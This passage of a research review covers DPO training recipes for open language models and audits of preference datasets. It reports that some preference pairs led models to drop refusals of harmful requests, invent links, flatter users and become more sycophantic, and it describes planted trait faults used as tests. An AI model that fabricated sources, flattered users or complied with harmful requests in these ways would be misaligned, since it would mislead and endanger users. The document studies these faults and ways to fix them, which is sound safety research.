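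| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2 pairs | 55.5 |
| Judged pairs, newer judge and models | 55.4 |
| + responses from weak models | 56.3 |
| + worst response always rejected | 57.4 |
| Large model over small model | 57.6 |
| Both kinds combined | 60.4 |

Ettinger and colleagues think the first attempt failed because nearly all the newer models wrote good responses, so the two responses in a pair differed little in quality. Combining the two kinds of pairs worked best, but about 70% of the gain over large-over-small pairs alone came from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard.

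The pairs also favoured long answers. In a fifth of the judged pairs, the chosen response was more than 538 tokens longer than the rejected one, and the large-over-small pairs were similar. For chat and multi-turn conversations, the developers kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This limit lowered mathematics scores after DPO, but the model did better after reinforcement learning. They suspect that shorter answers made better use of the 8,192 tokens the 7B model could write per response at that stage.

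### Loss and settings

All the Olmo 3 models were trained using length-normalised DPO with a β of 5, batches of 128 pairs and one pass over the data. Other settings varied between models.

| Model | Pairs | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 150,000 | 0.00000008 |
| Think 32B | 200,000 | 0.00000007 |
| Instruct 7B | 260,000 | 0.000001 |

The learning rate for Instruct 7B was more than 12 times that for Think 7B, although both came from the same base model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) tested five rates for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, and the best was 0.000002, nearly 30 times the rate for Think 32B. A published learning rate is therefore a poor guide for a different model or dataset.

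Ettinger and colleagues also tuned the number of pairs. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 and on logic puzzles stopped improving at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, kept rising with more pairs. They chose the final checkpoints partly by benchmark scores and partly by reading the models' answers to a set of test questions.

### Scores before and after DPO

The table shows the 7B models after each stage. Each score is an average of three evaluation runs.

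| Benchmark | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
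| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |

DPO produced nearly all of Think's improvement in programming after SFT, but lowered its MATH and IFEval scores by 2 points each. Repeated evaluations of the same model typically vary by 0.3 points on MATH and 0.9 on IFEval, so this variation is unlikely to explain both drops. Reinforcement learning then raised both scores above their SFT levels.

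DPO helped Instruct more, especially in mathematics and chat. Some of the mathematics gain may come from longer written solutions, because scores on MATH and AIME rise with response length and the length filter did not cover mathematics pairs. These benchmarks also do not measure some side effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the 7B model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO.

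### What DPO adds to the other stages

Ettinger and colleagues tested whether more SFT could have replaced DPO. A development version of Think 7B averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. DPO raised the average to 72.9, while further SFT on only the chosen responses lowered it to 64.5. They suspect that these responses were weaker than the model's earlier SFT data. But Qwen3 32B, which wrote the responses, averaged 83.2 on the same benchmarks, so training on a stronger model's responses was not enough to improve Think 7B.

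They also ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning from the SFT model and from the DPO model.

| Stages | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT and RL | 71.9 |
| SFT, DPO and RL | 74.1 |

After reinforcement learning, the model trained with DPO still scored 2.2 points higher than the one trained only with SFT, though each score comes from a single evaluation run. The advantage persisted on AlpacaEval 2, where reinforcement learning barely improved scores, and disappeared on a set of mathematics problems that reinforcement learning directly targeted. The DPO model was also more likely than the SFT model to solve an AIME problem at least once in 32 attempts. That may make it a better starting point for reinforcement learning, which can only reward correct answers that the model sometimes finds.

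DPO took far less computing time than reinforcement learning. For Think 32B, testing a full range of learning rates took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per run. The first round of reinforcement learning took about five days on 224 GPUs, and the developers later continued it for another 21 days to make Olmo 3.1 Think. The extension raised the AIME 2025 score from 72.5 to 78.1 but removed what remained of DPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2. DPO had raised that score from 69.1 to 78.6, but it fell to 74.2 after the first round of reinforcement learning and to 69.1 after the extension.

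### Llama 3, Tulu 3 and Apertus 1.5

Other developers have built their pairs differently and placed DPO elsewhere in the pipeline.

| Model | Order of stages | Source of responses | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | SFT and DPO, repeated six times | Several of Meta's own models | Annotators |
| Tulu 3 (2024) | SFT, DPO, RL | Pool of 22 models, plus the Tulu SFT model | Mainly GPT-4o |
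| Olmo 3 (2025) | SFT, DPO, RL | Mainly Qwen3 32B and 0.6B for Think; a wider pool for Instruct | Model size, plus GPT-4.1 for Instruct |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | SFT, RL, DPO | The model in training, plus prepared pairs for the 70B version | A judge model |

Meta collected new comparisons in each round of training Llama 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Annotators compared responses from two different models, and in some cases an edited response ranked above both. Meta made the prompts harder as the models improved. It trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far but used only the latest batches for DPO, which kept the pairs closer to what the current model would write.

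Llama 3 had no reinforcement learning stage. Its reward model only selected the best of several sampled responses for supervised fine-tuning. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, reports that Meta also tried PPO but found that DPO performed better and needed less compute for large models. PPO performed slightly better than DPO in the controlled comparisons, which used much smaller models.

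Tulu 3 used a single pass through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards instead of repeated rounds of training, and Olmo 3 later adopted the same sequence. The RLHF Book's *from research to practice* describes how GPT-4o rated responses from a pool of 22 models to create Tulu 3's preference data.

Apertus is a family of open models from Swiss public institutions. The first version, described in *Apertus* (2025), was trained with SFT and then alignment. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, added reinforcement learning between the two stages and used DPO for alignment. During DPO, the 8B model generated responses and a judge model rated them. The 70B model also learned from pairs prepared in advance. Both runs covered about 243,000 prompts and took less than 12 hours, on 24 nodes for the 8B model and 144 for the 70B model.

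DPO raised the average score on the developers' benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% for the 8B model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the 70B model. The 70B model gained 25.9 points on chat and 4.8 on mathematics, and its share of degenerate outputs fell from 10.6% to 3.3%. Scores in thinking mode rose too, although the models had trained with thinking switched off. DPO can therefore still improve models substantially after reinforcement learning, but these gains are not comparable with Olmo 3's because the benchmarks and preference pairs differ.

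### From the main method to an optional stage

The DPO paper appeared in May 2023, but Lambert recalls that developers took until the autumn to find data and settings that worked. Zephyr-Beta and Tulu 2 then showed that small teams could train good assistants with DPO. In 2024, Llama 3 and Tulu 3 made it a standard part of training recipes for open models. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 shifted developers' priorities to large-scale reinforcement learning, which became the main source of improvement.

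By 2026, many developers of large open-weight models seem to have dropped DPO. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) outlines the recipes for DeepSeek V4, MiMo Flash v2, Nemotron 3 Ultra, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MAI-Thinking-1, and none of the outlines includes a DPO stage. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 go from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI (2026) credits its reinforcement learning recipe with sustained improvement in MAI-Thinking-1.

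DeepSeek V4, MiMo Flash v2 and Nemotron 3 Ultra use multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Each developer first trains separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding. A general model then writes its own responses, and training moves its probability for each token towards that of the relevant specialist. This gives the model feedback on every token, whereas a preference label covers a whole response. Lambert and Timbers attribute the method's appeal partly to the conflicts that arise when one reinforcement learning run has to improve many skills at once.

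These outlines are brief and may omit smaller stages. The MiMo specialists were trained with what Lambert and Timbers call older-style recipes, which could include DPO.

Other developers have kept DPO, as in Apertus 1.5. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a preliminary Instruct model trained with SFT and then DPO on Olmo 3's preference pairs, with no reinforcement learning. Angarano, Bertolotti and colleagues put DPO between two rounds of reinforcement learning for Domyn-Small, a reasoning model with 10 billion parameters. In these examples, DPO remains in use mainly in smaller models and publicly documented projects, where its low compute requirements matter more.

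### Limits of the evidence from training reports

Developers mostly publish the recipe that worked, so an outsider usually cannot tell how many alternatives a team tried. Olmo 3's developers are an exception in that they also reported judged pairs that failed. Developers also tend to choose checkpoints using some of the benchmarks they later report, which makes a training stage look more effective than it would on new tasks. To detect this problem in Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues monitored a separate set of benchmarks during development.

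The effect of DPO is also hard to separate from the effects of the data and the other training stages. Olmo 3's DPO stage introduced both a new loss and text from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B. The experiment with further SFT helps to separate these two effects, but most reports contain no such test. The Olmo 3 and Apertus results also do not establish whether DPO works better before or after reinforcement learning, because neither team reports trying both orders on the same model.

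Developers can misidentify why a training stage seems to harm a model. After DPO, Apertus 1.5 8B was trained in a final stage to follow a published charter of values. The developers left this stage out of the 70B model because it seemed to damage mathematical ability. After the release, they traced the damage to inconsistent tokenizer settings between the two stages.

Published checkpoints let outsiders check some of these claims. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses checkpoints from OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 to track how models change from stage to stage. But even open models have incomplete records. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) notes that the logged settings for OLMo 2's reinforcement learning are not public, and that the learning rates in its experiment names differ from those in the published commands. The leading closed laboratories say little about their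 preference pairs, so open recipes cannot show how much the strongest models still rely on DPO.

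## Audits of preference datasets and predictions of what they teach

Researchers audit public preference datasets to find wrong labels, to predict how training on the data will change a model, or to trace a change they have already observed back to particular pairs. Their claims are most convincing when they then alter the pairs, train again and measure the result.

### How many labels look wrong

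*When Data is the Algorithm* compares five open datasets: the Tulu 3 mix, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, Code-Preference-Pairs and ORPO, a general-purpose set that shares its name with the training objective. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled each prompt by task, difficulty and quality. A separate reward model then scored both responses in each pair.

In four of the datasets, the reward model scored the chosen response higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. That share was higher in Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because syntax errors and missing features are easy to spot. In HelpSteer, most score differences were close to zero, which means that many of its pairs compare responses of nearly equal quality.

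A disagreement does not prove that the label is wrong, because reward models also make mistakes. If 90% of labels were right, the reward model picked the better response 80% of the time and their errors were unrelated, the labels and the model would agree on only 74% of pairs. A second reward model gave similar results, but reward models can share biases. Geng and colleagues' experiments also showed that disputed labels need not do much harm.

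The researchers used their annotations to build UltraMix, a new mix of pairs from all five datasets. The first version kept only pairs with good prompts and a label that matched the reward model's ranking, and dropped those with the lowest-scoring chosen responses. Training on this version gave worse results than training on the Tulu 3 mix in programming and in following precise instructions, so they added more pairs in two steps. The table gives averages over 14 benchmarks.

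| Preference pairs | Number | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 0 | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Tulu 3 mix | 271,000 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, first version | 170,000 | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| + mathematics and code | 187,000 | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| + information seeking and reasoning | 190,000 | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The final mix also produced the best average score on six other models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Filtering by prompt quality, task or reward alone was not enough. The last 3,000 pairs had prompts of only average quality, which the first version's filter had excluded.

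The researchers revised the mix after seeing its scores on the same benchmarks, so some of the gain may come from fitting the mix to those tests. Those last 3,000 pairs make up less than 2% of the final mix but account for about a third of its lead over the Tulu 3 mix on Llama. An effect that large from so few pairs needs repeated runs to confirm it. The benchmarks did not test refusals or flattery, so either could have changed without affecting the average.

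### What human raters reward

A reward model can flag a pair without showing what is wrong with it. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for readable explanations of the labels in seven datasets. They convert each response in a pair into a vector with a text-embedding model and subtract one vector from the other. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network, then describes the difference using features from a list of 32 learned for each dataset, with about four features for a typical pair.

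A language model names each feature based on five pairs in which that feature is strong. Finally, a regression estimates how the feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
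| Anthropic human feedback | Complies with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Anthropic's raters penalised compliance with dangerous requests, while visitors to Chatbot Arena penalised refusals and often voted for toxic answers. Mixing the two datasets therefore trains a model on conflicting preferences about when to refuse. The Arena votes help explain why safety fell when Ivison and colleagues trained a model on them.

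The sustainability result shows how a label can mislead. Three quarters of the Community Alignment raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the environment probably does not explain the result. The examples suggest they disliked sustainability advice because it was irrelevant to the question. A model trained on these preferences could still learn to avoid the subject when it is relevant.

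Movva and colleagues tested one finding by flipping the labels on the 1,000 Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the corrected data ranked 46.2% of safety questions correctly, up from 8.9%; guessing would give 25%. Its other scores barely changed. They did not train a chatbot on the corrected pairs, so the effect on a chatbot's answers is unknown. Their features also captured only about two thirds of the improvement over chance that an ordinary reward model achieved, so the named preferences don't fully explain the labels.

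### Predicting the effect of DPO from internal features

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) use the internal features of the model that will be trained on the pairs, instead of text embeddings, which do not depend on that model. They check their predictions by training it. The work comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks. Goodfire announced the method in June 2026 in *Predictive Data Debugging*, which also advertises Silico, the commercial platform into which the company is building the method.

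The main version of the method works as follows:

1. Fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on Olmo 3's SFT data and stop before DPO.
2. Train an SAE on the model's activations, the numbers it computes at an intermediate layer while reading text. Each SAE feature responds to some recurring pattern.
3. Run the model over both responses in every pair and record how often each feature is active.
4. Group features that tend to be active together, because single features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour.
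5. Group pairs whose responses involve similar features, ignoring which response was chosen.
6. Within each group of pairs, measure which features are more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones.

For one pair and one group of n features, let n₊ be the number of features active above a small threshold only in the chosen response, and n₋ the number active only in the rejected one. These counts give the pair's score u. The method then takes the average score inside a group of pairs and subtracts the average outside it:

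$$u = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{n}, \qquad \text{difference} = \bar{u}_{\text{inside}} - \bar{u}_{\text{outside}}$$

Suppose refusal features average −0.30 in pairs about fictional crimes and −0.05 in the other pairs. The difference of −0.25 suggests that the crime pairs discourage refusals much more than the rest of the dataset does. Subtracting the average for the other pairs removes effects common to all pairs, such as long chosen responses activating more features. Bhalla and colleagues discard any result that changes sign between two halves of the data.

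A second version groups pairs by features of their prompts, so it can find lessons that apply only in a narrow context, such as flattery in answers about physics.

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model with DPO on Dolci, Olmo 3's set of about 260,000 pairs. They sampled answers to Dolci prompts before and after training and measured how much each group of features had changed. The main version's predictions accounted for 90% of the variation between feature groups (R² = 0.9), and the prompt-based version's accounted for 58%. The prompt-based version's groups often contain about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model much.

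A good fit is plausible in theory because the first DPO step follows the average difference between chosen and rejected responses. But R² depends mostly on the feature groups that change a lot, so a value of 0.9 does not guarantee accurate predictions for rare behaviours. The test also used prompts from the training set and measured internal features, which are only a proxy for what a user would notice.

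### Unintended lessons in Dolci

The most serious finding was that DPO on Dolci weakened refusals. In one preference pair, the prompt describes a lawless fictional world and asks the model to play a rogue AI looking for a drug dealer. The chosen response plays along and the rejected one refuses. When asked to describe an illegally modified gun for a supposed thriller, the model declined before DPO but tried to comply afterwards.

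The same weakening appeared in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Goodfire trained on the Tulu 3 pairs instead. But DPO also reduced refusals of harmless requests, so part of the change was an improvement.

The prompt-based version revealed narrower faults. When users asked for resources on sensitive topics, the DPO model added many more links, nearly all of them invented. It also began to praise users who asked nonsensical but profound-sounding questions about physics. In another group of pairs, the prompts are requests for stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The chosen responses are detailed scenes and the rejected ones are polite refusals. The trained model became enthusiastic about such requests, a change few developers would think to test for.

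Sycophancy in general hardly changed in these tests, whereas *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* had found a large increase in Olmo 3 7B. The two results do not show whether Dolci teaches sycophancy in general, because they come from different models and tests, and Bhalla and colleagues' model already scored high for sycophancy before DPO.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) later accepted, in its own account of the work, that Dolci pairs caused part of the loss of refusals. It pointed out that Goodfire could trace the fault only because the individual pairs and intermediate checkpoints were public.

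### Planted goblins and partial repairs

Bhalla and colleagues also planted known faults to test whether they could remove them. To create one fault, they rewrote the responses to 5% of the SFT prompts to mention goblins. They also created new preference pairs for 5% of the DPO prompts, with goblins mentioned only in the chosen response. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated questions. Each of four corrections sharply reduced that share.

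Goodfire presents the experiment as proof that the method can find and fix a fault. According to *Anatomy of Post-Training*, the researchers already knew the trait and used separately written examples to locate it inside the model. The test is therefore better evidence that the method can fix a fault than that it can find one. Planted faults may also be easier to detect than natural ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* examines this concern with 54 small models and concludes that interpretability tools' results depend strongly on how researchers train the behaviour into the model.

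The four corrections act on different parts of training. Data filtering removes examples or tokens linked to the unwanted trait. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the trait during training, so that the model has less need to adopt it as a default. Activation steering pushes the model's internal state towards the trait during training, for the same reason. Reward shaping subtracts λs(x, y) from the reward, where s measures how strongly a response shows the trait. Substituting DPO's implicit reward gives the loss

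$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta h + \lambda\,[\,s(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - s(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\,]\big)$$

If the added term is 2 for a pair whose chosen response shows the trait, the pair's weight at the start of training is 0.12 instead of 0.50, because the trait already accounts for the label. If the rejected response shows the trait instead, the weight is 0.88. R-DPO corrects for length in the same way.

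Reward shaping was the most reliable way to restore refusals in the four models tested, and it kept most of the benchmark gains from DPO. A larger λ produced more refusals of harmful requests. Inoculation prompting did not consistently improve refusals, although it had worked on the planted traits.

The narrower faults were harder to correct. On average, the best corrections reduced invented links, physics-related flattery, occasional fan fiction and a tendency to recognise benchmark questions. Only the reduction in links was statistically significant, and the model still invented more of them than before DPO. Removing the fan-fiction pairs did not fully eliminate the fan fiction, and Bhalla and colleagues found a larger group of similar examples in the SFT data.

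They attribute the partial failures to overlapping behaviours. For example, corrections aimed at bold text also reduced emojis and tables. A correction for flattery about physics has to separate flattery from everything else the model has learned about answering physics questions.

### Tracing a fault back to its pairs

Developers often discover a fault only after training. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* investigates one in OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model complied with many harmful requests it had previously refused, but only if the prompt included a formatting instruction such as a 50-word limit.

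The researchers represented this change as a direction in the model's activations. To find it, they collected 150 prompts that the SFT model refused and the DPO model complied with. They ran both answers to each prompt through the SFT model, averaged the activations over each answer, and subtracted the refusal's average from the compliant answer's. The mean of these differences is the probe. They then calculated the same kind of difference for each training pair, chosen minus rejected, and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences aligned with the probe. This resembles an influence calculation that uses activations instead of gradients.

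The researchers next changed the data and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. They measured harmful responses on 120 real user prompts that they had not used to build the probe.

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels of those 30,000 pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from the four most problematic of 20 source models | 84% |

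Removing the top-ranked pairs did not lower scores for school mathematics, precise instructions or unnecessary refusals. Swapping their labels slightly lowered the mathematics score.

Goodfire takes the success of swapping as a sign that many of the labels were wrong. The retraining result alone doesn't show this, because swapping a pair reverses its first gradient and so starts with twice the effect of removing the pair, whether or not the original label was right. The content of the pairs is better evidence. In the five highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response wrote explicit or demeaning material and the rejected one declined. Whether each label was wrong still depends on the developer's policy. One of the prompts, for example, asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance.

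At the other end of the ranking, the chosen responses refused and the rejected ones complied, so the dataset contained strong examples of both compliance and refusal. The ranking shows which pairs encourage compliance, but not why they outweighed the pairs that encourage refusal.

### When removing examples has little effect

Refusals may be unusually easy to change by removing data. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee studied seven behaviours that appear during SFT. They trained a low-rank adapter for Olmo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and scored each example's likely contribution to a behaviour. They then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% and trained again.

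For most behaviours, removing the flagged examples worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording close to "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top-scoring 10% did not make the model say it less. Deleting bold formatting from every example did not reduce the share of answers with bold text. Refusal was the exception. Removing the flagged examples reduced it, and adding them to a set of coding problems brought it back.

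Training only on coding problems also produced most of the other behaviours, though some were weaker. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them as part of a general assistant character, which almost any chat data can bring out. Their experiments used SFT and a small adapter, so the result may not carry over to full DPO. But Goodfire's clearest successes at removing natural faults also involve refusals, and in the fan-fiction experiment, too, removing the obvious examples was not enough.

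### Predicting changes in values

In July 2026, another group asked whether preference pairs could predict changes in a model's broader values. They gave Olmo 3 7B about 44,000 questions that each required a choice between two values, and used a Bradley–Terry model to rank 265 values at each training stage. Values linked to caution, such as sensitivity to trauma, rose during SFT and fell during DPO. Reinforcement learning changed the ranking much less.

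For DPO, researchers averaged the difference in activations between chosen and rejected responses over the dataset, then measured how well this average aligned with a direction for each value. For most of the models they trained, this alignment predicted the ranking of changes in the values better than chance. A random 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions to the whole, so the differences that produced them were spread widely through the data. However, many values rose or fell together with the model's tendency to refuse, so this one factor may explain much of the predictions' success.

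The method failed on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs. It predicted a safer model because the chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones, but training made the model less safe. This was probably because even the chosen responses were far less safe than the model's own responses before training. The result suggests a limit to Geng and colleagues' finding that a model can improve by learning from pairs of weak responses.

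The effect also depended on what the model already tended to do. Training on 16,000 of Olmo 3's pairs changed the model's values more with the labels swapped than with the original labels, and the swapped labels moved the values towards refusal. The average difference between the responses is the same size in both cases, so that difference alone would not predict the larger change.

*From Data to Behavior* describes another method, which averages a model's internal representations of a dataset and adds the result to the model's activations while it answers test questions, without training it on the dataset. This uses about 20% of the GPU resources of fine-tuning. Someone still has to choose the questions, so the method is better suited to checking for a suspected bias than to finding an unexpected one.

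### Reading, judging and measuring

A person who reads a pair can notice faults that no one has defined in advance. For example, manual inspection revealed that the new links were invented, while the internal features showed only that the model produced more of them. But at one minute per pair, reading all of Dolci would take more than 4,300 hours. Reading a few pairs also gives little idea of what the dataset teaches overall when thousands of others teach the opposite.

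A language model can audit a preference dataset by reading every pair, which works well when the fault is clear. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 harmless conversations with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave more widely when it is trained on them. Each auditing method then picked 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method | Share of risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
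|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50% | 13.9% |
| Gradients | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 68% | 6.1% |
| Trained probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0% |

The ranking was different for OLMo 2, where the judge scored how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one. The probe worked better when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but the judge and the gradient method did better with the smallest number of removals. A fault that depends on both a harmful request and a formatting instruction is harder to describe to a judge than bad financial advice. Scoring the whole dataset cost about US$30 with the probe (excluding the cost of building it), US$320 with the gradient method and US$500 with the judge.

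LLM judges also have biases. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* notes that most research tests for biases already suspected, and finds that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a good way to discover others. If the same type of model labels the pairs and later audits them, it may miss its own labelling errors.

Internal features can reveal patterns that nobody thought to look for and that are too weak to see in any single pair. They are also the most promising way to detect deliberate selection for a hidden trait when the responses look ordinary to a reader. But an SAE can split one behaviour into many narrow features, and the short names language models give them are often incomplete. Movva and colleagues therefore treat a feature's name as a starting point and recommend reading pairs in which the feature is strong, weak and absent.
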